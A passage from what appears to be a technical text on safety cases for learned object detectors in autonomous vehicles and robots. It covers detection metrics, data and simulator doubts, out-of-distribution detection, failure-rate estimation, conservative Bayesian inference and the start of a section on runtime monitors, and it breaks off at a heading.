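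The GPS claim is relative, so a detector that used to report 50 non-existent lights a day would still report 10. The claim doesn't cover missed lights, which the guard could make more common. If the guard rejects any light that is not on the map, it may reject a real one that the city installed last week.

### Support from trials and from development

Bloomfield and colleagues first separate the learned recognition from the sensor's other properties, such as its tolerance of heat and damp, which engineers can test on a bench. They then support the claim about recognition with evidence of how the sensor behaves in trials and how the team developed it.

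Trials range from pure simulation to public roads. In a fully virtual trial, the team can stage accidents without risk and repeat them exactly, but the artificial images may not match a real camera's resolution or timing, and no bumps shake the camera. Feeding artificial scenes to the vehicle's actual computer tests the hardware, but not how the detector handles a real street. A test track provides real light and some real surprises, but the team has less control and can't repeat trials as exactly. Public roads are the most realistic setting and the most dangerous for other people.

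The development evidence covers the algorithm, the software tools, the data and the training. Published results and earlier use can support the choice of algorithm. The team has to show that it has enough data, that the images are varied and checked, and that they contain the relevant features. It also has to show that the training followed a sound process, was done by competent staff and produced the right results. An attacker may have planted misleading examples in the data, or the network may have learned to rely on irrelevant features.

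Public benchmarks are better evidence of a detector's speed than of its accuracy. If YOLO processes 20 benchmark images a second on representative hardware, it will probably process the vehicle's images at a similar rate. Its accuracy is much less likely to carry over, because the benchmark images are unlikely to resemble the vehicle's surroundings. A team that has tested a traffic-light detector on specialised data still needs to show that the lights in that data represent those on the vehicle's route, and that later fine-tuning has not made the detector worse.

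The development evidence gives the team some prior confidence in the sensor, which the trials then raise or lower. Bloomfield and colleagues call the side claim that justifies this combination "extremely important and technically challenging". Deriving a failure rate from the combined evidence requires separate mathematics, illustrated in the next section with underwater and ground robots. The two kinds of evidence may also share a weakness. If neither the training images nor the trial route includes wheelchair users, a successful trial would raise confidence in the detector without providing any evidence that it can detect them.

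### Measuring a detector

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a score. Three basic measures compare these boxes with the ones that people have drawn:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes the detector drew

recall = objects found / all objects present

overlap = area shared by the two boxes / total area the two boxes cover

Testers count a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by enough, often at least 0.5. Suppose the shuttle's test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the detector draws 960 boxes, of which 900 each overlap a different pedestrian's true box by at least 0.5. Its precision is 900/960, or 94%, and its recall is 900/1,000, or 90%. If the testers require an overlap of 0.75 instead, perhaps only 720 boxes count as correct. Precision then falls to 75% and recall to 72%, although the detector and the images are the same.

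Overlap is a crude measure of what a vehicle needs from a detector. Bloomfield and colleagues show that a box 41% too large in both directions has an overlap of about 0.5, and so does a box of the right size shifted by 18% in both directions. The oversized box would make the shuttle give the pedestrian extra room, whereas the shifted one could leave part of her body in space that the shuttle treats as empty.

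The detector ignores any box whose score falls below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold might raise recall to 95% by adding 50 more pedestrians, but it might also add 390 false boxes and bring precision down to 68%. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number. If *p*(*r*) is the best precision the detector can achieve with a recall of at least *r*, then:

average precision = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

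Mean average precision, the usual headline figure, averages this again across object types and often across several overlap limits. It is useful for comparing detectors, but a vehicle runs its detector at one threshold, so its safety case needs the precision and recall at that threshold.

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct, so about 90% of its boxes with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Suppose that 180 of the shuttle's 200 boxes with that score are correct, which is exactly 90%. If 20 of the 200 come from scenes under street lights and only 11 of those are correct, the detector is still badly overconfident after dark.

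### Why a good average is not enough

The shuttle's overall recall of 90% could conceal a similar problem:

| Lighting | Pedestrians | Found | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Daylight | 900 | 858 | 95% |
| Street lights | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A shuttle that relied on this detector would be far more dangerous at night than one would expect from the average score. The average also depends on the mix of images, so the team could raise it by adding more daytime scenes, without changing the detector.

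Even when each condition has its own figure, a missed child at 10 metres counts the same as a missed adult at 60 metres. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, complain that researchers often treat recall or accuracy as a measure of safety. They point out that even at 99%, failures in the remaining 1% are enough to cause serious hazards, and the consequences depend on what the rest of the system does.

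A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may miss the same person in later frames, so seeing each person in many frames may help less than it would if misses were independent. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a pedestrian tracker that had a recall of about 76% and still mostly lost 21.9% of the people. If the tracker had an independent 24% chance of missing someone in each frame, the probability of it missing the same person in more than 80% of 20 frames would be less than one in a million. Its record suggests that some people are persistently hard to detect. Adding cameras raises the same issue. Two cameras that each find 85% of vehicles would both miss only about 2% if their misses were unrelated.

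AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method for building a learned component's safety case alongside the component. Its stop-sign detector example shows how a team might turn a safety need into something it can measure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At 30 frames a second, the limit on false signs would still allow one every three or four seconds, so the vehicle has to compare frames before it acts.

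Paterson and colleagues then translate all three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. They recognise that the team must show that this threshold satisfies the original requirements. They also require the same score across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign, so that good results in clear weather cannot hide poor results in bad weather. The score still doesn't reveal persistent misses, because pooling over frames makes a detector that occasionally misses each sign indistinguishable from one that never detects a few of them.

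Bloomfield and colleagues describe two alternative measures that distinguish uncertainty from confident error: the share of inputs the detector gets right with a high score, and the share it gets wrong with a high score. These suit a vehicle that can slow down when it is uncertain. On a set of German traffic signs, some methods were confidently right on more than 80% of inputs and confidently wrong on less than 0.1%. That is closer to what a safety case needs, but the vehicle might have to slow down at nearly one sign in five.

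The detection scores in the Dstl templates are out of date, but the reasons for distrusting an average still apply. The best detector then listed for COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, had a mean average precision of 0.588, or 0.766 at an overlap of 0.5. The best average recall was 0.69, even when a detector could draw 100 boxes per image. Bloomfield and colleagues thought this was probably at least ten times short of what a vehicle would need if it relied on the detector alone. YOLO did better on the narrower task of finding traffic lights in San Diego, with an average precision of 0.885. The detectors behind these scores could find only objects on a fixed list, but by 2026 researchers could give a general image model the name of an object and have it search a picture for that object.

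### Doubts about the data

Bloomfield and colleagues list 18 defeaters for the sensor template, with possible answers. Some are ordinary doubts about test equipment and procedures, which an audit can often settle. Others have no ready answer. For example, performance measures may be hard to compare and combine, and the only answer listed is further research.

One doubt is that the images may not represent the streets where the vehicle will drive. The proposed answers are to review the data when setting the requirements, justify how the team collected it, compare how often various features occur, and add images to fill the gaps. In the AMLAS example, the images come from Germany but the vehicle will drive in the UK. The team removes images of signs that are not used on UK roads and argues that the German camera is similar enough to the vehicle's. These steps remove the doubt about foreign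 signs but only reduce the doubt about other differences between German and British streets, because a team can compare only the features it thought to record. Even the background can matter, since the golf cart's detector classified a car on a white panel as a bed.

Adding training data from the country where a detector will be used may not be enough to make it work well there. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a YOLO traffic-light detector trained on German, American and Brazilian images had an average precision of 0.85 on a German test set, 0.51 on an American one and 0.55 on a Brazilian one. Evidence that the training data included all three countries would therefore not have established that the detector worked equally well in each.

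Labels can also be wrong. The template suggests more validation checks, more diverse data and better guidance for the people who label the images. AMLAS adds training for those people and random checks of their work. If checkers examine 3,000 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that they would judge fewer than about 1 label in 1,000 to be wrong. This can remove nearly all doubt about careless labelling, but it is less effective for mistakes that the checkers may also make. For example, the labeller, the checker and the detector may all overlook a person in dark clothes beside a dark hedge, and the test would then not record the detector's miss.

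To address gaps in the coverage of rare cases, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest recreating known incidents, deliberately sampling unusual cases, and analysing the test cases to find difficult ones. Such tests can settle a doubt about a particular case, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, but they can only reduce the general doubt about rare cases, because nobody can deliberately sample cases that nobody has imagined. Hodge and colleagues add that real examples of the most serious cases can be expensive and dangerous to collect.

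AMLAS makes part of this problem countable. The stop-sign example has four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues require data for every viable one. The team in their example finds too few images with heavy rain and makes synthetic ones. These supply the missing combinations, but whether they prepare the detector for real heavy rain depends on how closely the artificial rain resembles it.

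AMLAS also deliberately includes a higher proportion of difficult cases in the final test set than the detector would meet in use. This is a good way to find faults, but the miss rate on such a set does not estimate the miss rate in use. That estimate requires cases drawn at random from the operational profile, so a team that wants both to find faults and to state a failure rate needs two test sets.

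### When the test resembles the training

A detector can do well on a test because the test images are nearly the same as those it learned from. If a team splits a video at random, one frame may go into the training set and the next, a thirtieth of a second later, into the test set. The detector will recognise the same pedestrian against the same wall, and the test result will be weak evidence of how well it detects other pedestrians.

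The Dstl template has no defeater specifically for this. The closest ones concern a network that has learned its training examples too narrowly, and a poor division between training and validation data. The template addresses these with tests designed to detect such overtraining and guidelines for dividing the data. Its traffic-light evidence shows why a separate defeater would be useful. The detector improved clearly when developers added training images very similar to the test images, but the benefit of adding images from Paris was less clear.

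AMLAS deals with the problem more directly by separating the data into a set for building the model, a set for the developers' own tests, and a verification set that they do not use during development. Paterson and colleagues require people independent of the developers to collect and manage the verification data. Records showing that the sets come from different journeys and that the developers had no access to the verification set would nearly remove the doubt for the first test. Each time the team changes the detector after a failure and repeats the test on the same images, some of the doubt returns. Fresh images would restore the independence, but images from new journeys along the same few streets would still show little about other streets.

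AMLAS sets four criteria for the data in advance: they should be relevant to the intended setting, complete in covering the listed conditions, accurate in their labels, and balanced between types of object. The team then provides evidence for each criterion. The Dstl template starts with a claim that the data are adequate and attaches doubts, or defeaters, to it, so reviewers have an obvious place for an objection that fits none of the AMLAS criteria. Paterson and colleagues criticise the Dstl templates for not explaining how to link the development work to the safety case. That criticism seems fair, but they also leave open how to justify their own four criteria from a safety perspective. A team could sensibly use AMLAS to plan its evidence and then use defeaters to challenge it.

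### When the simulator differs from the street

Trials also have a data problem. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a simulator may show blocky figures, moving trees or pedestrians who walk impossibly fast. A detector may be right to reject such scenes. If the team also trains the detector on these scenes, the detector may learn to accept things that never occur.

The proposed answer is to use several simulations with different levels of realism, correct their known differences from reality, and run focused trials on difficult aspects. For the shuttle, engineers could park a van on a test track, send a dummy out from behind it, and recreate the scene in the simulator. If the simulated detector responds at 25 metres and the real one at 15, the simulator has an error that matters. Correcting it can remove the doubt about that scene. Agreement on 50 scenes would reduce the doubt about others,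 but mismatches could remain in scenes nobody has compared.

A team may train a network on large machines and then compress it to run on a small computer in the vehicle, which can reduce its accuracy. Tests on the original network cannot show whether this has happened, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's own hardware.

### Distribution shift and the limits of confidence scores

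The inputs may also change after a successful trial. The template calls for continued data collection and regular reassessment of the data sets and results. This reduces the doubt, but the vehicle will already have driven in the changed conditions by the time the new data reveal them. The later discussion of retraining and changing roads covers how a team should then update the detector and the case.

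Researchers distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but their correct labels do not change, from semantic shift, in which the detector encounters a kind of object it has never learned. Using a detector at night after training it on daytime images is an example of covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show that an input can also be unfamiliar for different reasons. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car meant for Europe. The training data may contain too few examples of a rare European sign, even though it is within that domain. The network may also fail to learn a European sign that the data covered adequately. A check on the car's location would not catch either of these last two problems.

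It would help if the detector could tell when an input was unfamiliar. Its score seems the obvious signal, but the score often means something else. YOLO's score combines the probability that an object is present with how well the box fits:

score = P(object present) × overlap with the true box

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a score of 50% could mean either that an object may not be there or that an object is certainly there but the box is inaccurate. The vehicle should probably respond differently in these two cases.

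Developers can train a network to produce a separate confidence value *c*. During training, they replace its answer with a mixture of that answer and the correct one:

adjusted answer = *c* × network's answer + (1 − *c*) × correct answer

A low *c* moves the adjusted answer closer to the truth, so the network is penalised less when it is wrong. The developers also penalise low values of *c*, because otherwise the network would always output zero. The resulting value can help separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but it depends on the size of the penalty and is not a probability. The developers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever they retrain the network.

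Another method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set will contain the right one, for example, 95% of the time. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it does not cover inputs from a different distribution, which are the concern here. An empty set of labels can still be a useful warning.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection to relying on the detector's own knowledge. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they argue that an ordinary classifier learns only what it needs to separate its known classes. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its internal features to flag dogs. This scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Training never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it gave many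 of them similar features.

Larger networks did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it still could not fully separate them on the harder sets. A real monitor would not have the advantage of training on the unfamiliar images. Choosing the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image improved results by more than 10 percentage points on average, but made them worse for other kinds. These experiments used image classifiers, not complete driving systems, but a detector trained only on its known objects faces the same difficulty, and a high score from it is poor evidence that an object is familiar.

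A second model can supply some of the missing knowledge. Hodge and colleagues report that CLIP, a model that links images with text, detected closely related unfamiliar images with over 90% accuracy when researchers gave it the names of the unfamiliar classes. Nobody can supply that list in advance for an open road.

The method in *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) does not need such a list. A detector labels each object it finds, and a general image model called SAM3 then searches the image for that label. If SAM3 finds nothing of that kind in the same place, the method marks the object as unknown. In one test, it wrongly marked 5.00% of known objects as unknown. Of this, 0.27 percentage points came from SAM3 failing to confirm a real object, and the other 4.73 came from the detector's mistakes, such as wrong labels. A warning about a mislabelled object could even be useful for a vehicle. But the 5.00%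 measures false alarms, and a safety case would also need evidence of how many unknown objects the method fails to mark.

The benchmarks make that hard to find out. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticises the standard test because it checks whether a method flags wrong boxes but ignores the true positions of the unknown objects. If the detector draws no box around a cow, the method has nothing to flag. The test images were also supposed to contain only unknown objects, but some contained people, which the detectors had been trained to recognise. *SAM3-O2D2* includes a similar case, in which the benchmark counted a correctly recognised bottle as an error because the image was supposed to contain no known objects.

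Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not detect danger perfectly, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but irrelevant to collisions, and a robot that stopped for it would be useless. Too many false alarms also lead operators to distrust the warnings. The time a check takes also matters, but few studies report it, let alone the worst-case time.

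In 2025, Hodge and colleagues still listed objects that closely resemble familiar ones as an open problem. When engineers find conditions that the training data cover poorly, they generally refine the requirements or reduce the operational design domain. For example, if a shuttle's detector was trained only on summer footage, the shuttle could stay in the depot when it snows until the team has collected enough winter images and tested the detector on them.

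## Learned classifiers in underwater and ground robots: estimating a failure rate

A safety case for a learned detector eventually needs a figure for how often the detector will be wrong in use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a way to calculate this figure for classifiers and tried it on a simulated underwater robot and a real ground robot. Dstl, which had commissioned the templates, also supported this work. *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems* published it in 2023.

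The argument is close to Assurance 2.0 in form. It uses the five argument blocks and side claims, cites the manifesto, and bases its requirements argument on the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. But it records no defeaters and doesn't aim for indefeasible confidence. Instead, it turns seven modelling assumptions into side claims that each team must justify for its own application. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, consider it a complement to Assurance 2.0 but find that it does not fully explore how its arguments fit into a case for a whole system. Xingyu Zhao is an author of both papers, so he is partly criticising his own work.

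### From a hazard to a required rate

The underwater robot inspects pipelines and power cables and then docks by itself. To find the hazards, Dong and colleagues asked what would happen if the data in each flow inside the robot were late, missing or wrong. If the detector mislabels an object, for example, the robot may come too close to a pipeline. A fault tree connects such errors to the accident through AND and OR gates. Engineers can use it to calculate the accident rate from the error rates, or work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to the error rate the classifier must achieve.

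Working backwards to a target for the classifier requires a tolerable accident rate. Dong and colleagues suggest basing this rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but warn that the data may not exist. Their study therefore describes how to derive the classifier's target but doesn't set one, so nobody can say whether the classifier they tested was good enough.

Dong and colleagues end up claiming, with a stated confidence, that the probability of misclassifying a random input is below the required figure. An "input" is the image in which an object first comes into view. Later images of the same object would not be independent, as with the persistently missed pedestrians in the previous section. The claim covers only classifying the object, and Dong and colleagues postponed the arguments about locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it.

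### The calculation

The method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells. In real image collections, pictures of different things differ by at least some minimum distance in their pixel values. If the cells are small enough compared with that distance, everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how likely an input in actual use is to fall in each cell. The method places a small, smooth bump over every collected data point and adds the bumps together, which gives an approximate operational profile.
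3. Feed the classifier random inputs from each cell and count the share it gets wrong.
4. Weight each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here λ is the probability of misclassifying the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that the input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell.

The following illustration uses invented numbers and only four cells, each much broader than a real one:

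| Cell | Probability in use | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear water, near object | 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Clear water, far object | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.10% |
| Cloudy water, near object | 0.10 | 2% | 0.20% |
| Cloudy water, far object | 0.05 | 20% | 1.00% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.36% |

The rarest cell contributes almost three quarters of the errors. If the robot moves to a site where far objects in cloudy water make up 20% of inputs and near objects in clear water only 45%, λ rises to about 4.3% with the same classifier.

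Both factors are estimates, so the method also carries their uncertainty through to the total:

97.5% upper bound = estimate + 1.96 × standard error

If only the 0.05 is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.01, then multiplying that standard error by the cell's 20% error rate gives λ a standard error of 0.2 percentage points and an upper bound of about 1.75%.

### What the studies found

Dong and colleagues first applied the method to points on a square divided into 62,500 cells, including a set of points from a Siemens Mobility challenge. They then used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). For each collection, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it.

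| Data | Training | Errors on an ordinary test | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Siemens points | Ordinary | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | Ordinary | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | Ordinary | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

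The CIFAR-10 rows best show why the method is useful. On the ordinary test, the first network made about half as many errors as the second. But it misclassified slightly altered images so often that its estimated λ was three times as high. A team that looked only at test accuracy would have chosen the first network, which was less reliable by this measure.

An assessor should be more suspicious of the rows where λ is far below the test error. Dong and colleagues explain the gap for the point data by the networks' robustness to small changes, and the gap for MNIST by a very uneven operational profile. The gap for the point data may instead come from how the method labels cells without data, as discussed below. The published upper bound for the Siemens points, 0.4899%, is also questionable, because it follows from the formula only if the column headed "variance" actually contains standard errors.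 If the column contains variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

In the underwater study, the team simulated a BlueROV2, a small commercial robot, in a copy of their laboratory's wave tank. The robot used YOLO to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The training images came from a larger simulated pool so that the test would not repeat the training scenes. Adversarial training lowered the estimated λ but also reduced the detector's average precision on the docking cage from 0.91 to 0.71, which matters because the robot has to dock by itself.

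The ground study used a real wheeled robot, a Jackal, and five traffic signs. This time adversarial training reduced accuracy much more. Mean average precision on the test images fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and precision on the one-way sign fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make a detector less reliable overall when it improves robustness but lowers accuracy too much.

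In both robot studies the estimates stabilized as the team sampled more cells. This shows that the calculation converges, but it could converge on the wrong number. In a separate medical study of a decision tool with 11 inputs, the team compared the method with direct sampling, and 100,000 random samples gave an equivalent result. That is encouraging for small problems, but neither robot study compared its estimates with errors counted over later missions.

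### The assumptions as defeaters

Doubts about three of the assumptions would be undercutting defeaters in an Assurance 2.0 case, because each could make the estimate worthless without showing that the true failure rate is high.

The first doubt is that nobody knows the operational profile. The method assumes that the collected data represent actual use, but developers usually balance their training data so that the network learns every category. Dong and colleagues propose reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile during operation. Estimating how often a kind of image occurs doesn't require labels, which makes this easier. The frequency of rare scenes is still hard to estimate, and these scenes produced most of the errors in the illustration.

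The second doubt concerns the size of the input space. Each image from the underwater robot consists of 196,608 numbers, and the number of cells grows exponentially with that figure. The team therefore used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the profile in that smaller space. They then drew cells only around images they had already collected, and tested a random sample of those cells. Scenes unlike any collected image have no cell, so they add nothing to λ.

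The method also assumes that all small pixel changes within a cell are equally likely, whereas real images vary with light, angle and silt. Khlaaf and Ryan objected to robustness proofs for the golf cart partly because nobody could say how large a change the proof should cover. The minimum distance between differently labelled images is a principled way to set that size. But the team has to estimate this distance from existing data, and it would shrink if two new images with different labels were closer together than any in that data.

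The third doubt is that the labels may be wrong. A cell that contains a labelled image takes its label from that image. If a cell has no labelled image, the method labels it by a majority vote among the classifier's own answers. Suppose the classifier calls 980 of 1,000 samples in such a cell "pipe" when they are cables. The vote labels the cell "pipe", and the method records a 2% error rate when the true rate is at least 98%.

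This could explain part of the gap between test errors and λ. The estimate was about a tenth of the test error for the sparse synthetic points, where many cells would be empty, and two thirds for the dense ones. Dong and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong if the classifier fails badly in some regions, and suggest looking for such regions or paying people to label more cells. Paying for labels seems better, at least for the cells with the most weight. If a cell contains conflicting labels, the method counts every input in it as an error, which is suitably conservative.

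### Why more testing does not settle it

A team could avoid these assumptions by testing the classifier directly on randomly drawn inputs, but this works only for modest failure rates. Even at the lowest estimate in the table, 0.018% for handwritten digits, a robot that classifies one new object a minute would make an error about every 94 hours.

Cars need far lower failure rates. Under the rule used to calculate the shuttle's 3,000 encounters, a company's cars would need to drive three billion miles without a death to give 95% confidence that their death rate is a tenth of American drivers'. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take more than 11 years to cover that distance, and 114 years to show a hundredfold improvement.

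Bloomfield and Rushby rely on conservative Bayesian inference to reduce the amount of testing needed. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Assessors can rarely justify a complete belief, but they may be able to justify part of one, such as 90% confidence that the system has no faults. In the conservative method, as described in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), they update every prior belief consistent with that part and use the worst result.

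With *p* for the probability of no faults and *f* for the failure rate if there are faults, as before, the chance of *n* more hours without failure after *r* failure-free hours is:

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ʳ]

Nobody knows *f*, so the assessor uses the value that makes the answer lowest. For 10,000 hours of clean tests and 100,000 hours of future operation, the formula gives:

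| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Worst-case chance of 100,000 more clean hours |
|---:|---:|
| 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% |

In the 90% row, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 40,000 hours. It would probably pass the tests and probably fail in service. The tests raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 93%, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the design and analysis done beforehand.

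### Bootstrapping and Koopman's objection

Bloomfield and Rushby call the year-by-year approval described earlier "bootstrapping". In their example, the lifetime goal is a billion hours and the first-year goal is perhaps 100,000, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. If each period is ten times as long as all the experience before it, the total passes a billion hours within five periods.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) that this explains how aircraft certification already works. An airliner type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but flight tests might provide only about 1,000. Those tests are enough if certifiers initially need confidence only in a small fleet's first six months or so.

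Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised bootstrapping. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he rejects it when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when developers start with justified prior confidence. He also objects that it exposes early adopters to more risk, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree. A first year without failures lowers the estimated failure rate for the second, so early users accept a higher estimated risk than later ones.

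They reply that the early risk is higher but still low enough. The developers show that the initial risk is tolerable, then use experience to reduce the estimate. This is a fair answer if the prior confidence is justified. In the 90% row above, the worst-case chance of a failure in the first period is 7%, which might be tolerable if a failure means a ruined inspection, but hardly if it means a fatal crash. Pedestrians near the first vehicles also share the risk, even though they did not choose to adopt the technology.

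Bootstrapping also assumes failure-free operation. When a failure occurs, Bloomfield and Rushby want it investigated promptly, as in aviation. They cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

### Prior confidence in a learned component

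The last row of the table applies to a learned detector, whose *p* is zero, so the method guarantees nothing. For aircraft software, Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating *p* by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met certain objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements, or by counting systems in service that had never failed that way. Detectors have no comparable history of one development process repeatedly producing systems that never fail.

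Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, adapt the inference to an imperfect classifier. Their assessor is confident that the error rate is below a strict target, not that it is zero. If *a* is that confidence, *t* the target and *b* the looser limit the safety case needs, then after *n* inputs without an error:

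worst-case confidence = *a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

For the invented shuttle, *b* is 1 miss in 1,000. If the team is already 90% confident that its detector misses no more than 1 in 100,000, it needs about 750 encounters without a miss to reach 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than *b*. With 50% prior confidence, it needs nearly 3,000, about as many as the standard test requires with no prior.

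The saving is modest. If *b* were one error in a billion, a team with 90% confidence in an even stricter target would still need about 750 million clean inputs. Salako and Muhammad's example assumes 90% confidence that a car's safety monitor makes fewer than about one error in nine billion classifications. They call the numbers illustrative, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would justify them for a classifier that learned from examples.

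They suggest independent tests, robustness analysis and experience with comparable systems, which experts would use to estimate a probability through a structured procedure. Dong and colleagues present their λ as another source of prior knowledge, but its assumptions then become part of the prior. If each of the three doubts above has an independent 10% chance of invalidating the estimate, confidence in it can be no higher than 73%, and the shuttle team needs nearly 2,000 clean encounters instead of 750.

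A single failure can reduce confidence much more than that. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who knows that the failure was, for example, a false alarm, and who cannot rule out that a reliable classifier would almost never raise one. If that is so, the false alarm must have come from an unreliable classifier, so the worst-case confidence drops to zero and no amount of failure-free operation restores it. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred would calculate a finite recovery time, which is too optimistic. Developers can avoid this problem by justifying a minimum rate for each type of error, but they need records that distinguish false alarms from missed dangers.

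Experience from another setting can also make a limited contribution to the prior. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new operating domain, which gives a conservative confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier domain raises this to about 0.90, where it levels off because further driving in the old domain cannot remove the doubt about how well that experience carries over.

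### Verifying a system that sees through a camera

Developers might also get prior confidence from a proof about the whole system, including its vision errors. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) divide the system's possible positions and speeds into tiles. For each tile, they measure how often the vision network makes errors of various sizes and put a confidence interval around each frequency. A model checker, a program that examines every sequence of steps the model allows, then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with those intervals.

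In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. The guaranteed chance of success was between 69% and 84%, depending on where the agent started. The guarantee also depended heavily on the width of the tiles. In a separate comparison, halving the width from one unit raised the guarantee from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low guarantee may therefore mean only that the model is too coarse.

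Peper and colleagues then check whether the guarantee still applies in a new environment. They collect fresh data there and calculate the probability that the new error frequencies fall within the old intervals. This probability was between 65% and 78% for four sets of data from the original conditions, and zero for each of ten strongly shifted environments, where the agent's actual success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%. A safety case could use such a check to support the claim that its evidence applies to a new site.

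The method is still far from handling a real car. The second test, a simulated car that climbs a hill using noisy images, had only two state variables, position and speed, yet its model needed about 23,000 transitions. Peper and colleagues name scale as the main limitation. They also summarise the check by the median over all tiles, so the vision could behave quite differently in nearly half of them without lowering the score much. They left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the original model. A change from summer clothes to winter coats may well be that small.

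## A monitor with three guards around a learned component

If a team cannot show that a learned sensor fails rarely enough, it can try to catch the failures while the vehicle is driving. Bloomfield and colleagues included a template for this in the set they wrote for Dstl. The sensor is again a camera with an object-detecting network, and a monitor checks its output and can override it. Nuclear plants use the same arrangement, with a simple protection system that monitors a complicated one and intervenes near a limit. The monitor consists of guards, which detect trouble, and recovery functions, which respond to it.

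### From a correct sensor to a handled failure

Without a monitor, the safety case has to show that the sensor's outputs are correct, or wrong only very rarely. With one, the team can in effect make a different claim:

*When the sensor fails in a way that could cause harm, the monitor detects it and the vehicle responds in time.*

The template supports this with claims that the sensor meets its own requirements, that the guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted envelope, and that the recovery functions bring it back. The envelope is the region of operation the developers have judged safe. A side claim has to show that the sensor, guards and recovery functions together make the system safe. Bloomfield and colleagues say the structure is unremarkable and that the important reasoning is in this side claim.

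The sensor can now be less reliable, but the team has more to show:

- An envelope must exist that is safe, leaves the vehicle useful and is easier to assure than the sensor. "Never drive faster than 15 kilometres per hour in fog" might qualify. "Never drive at a pedestrian" does not, because checking it takes a pedestrian detector.
- The guards must cover the failures that matter, including those where every output looks normal.
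- They must be quick. At 30 kilometres per hour, a guard that takes half a second uses up 4 metres of the invented shuttle's stopping distance.
- The recovery action must be safe where it happens, and stopping on a level crossing is not.
- False alarms must be rare enough that the shuttle is still worth riding and does not keep braking in front of other traffic.

In the template, only the sensor uses machine learning. This restriction is sensible because the guards need more assurance than the sensor, and a learned guard might be as hard to verify as the sensor. However, some of the guards need measurements that are themselves learned or hard to interpret.

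### What each guard can catch

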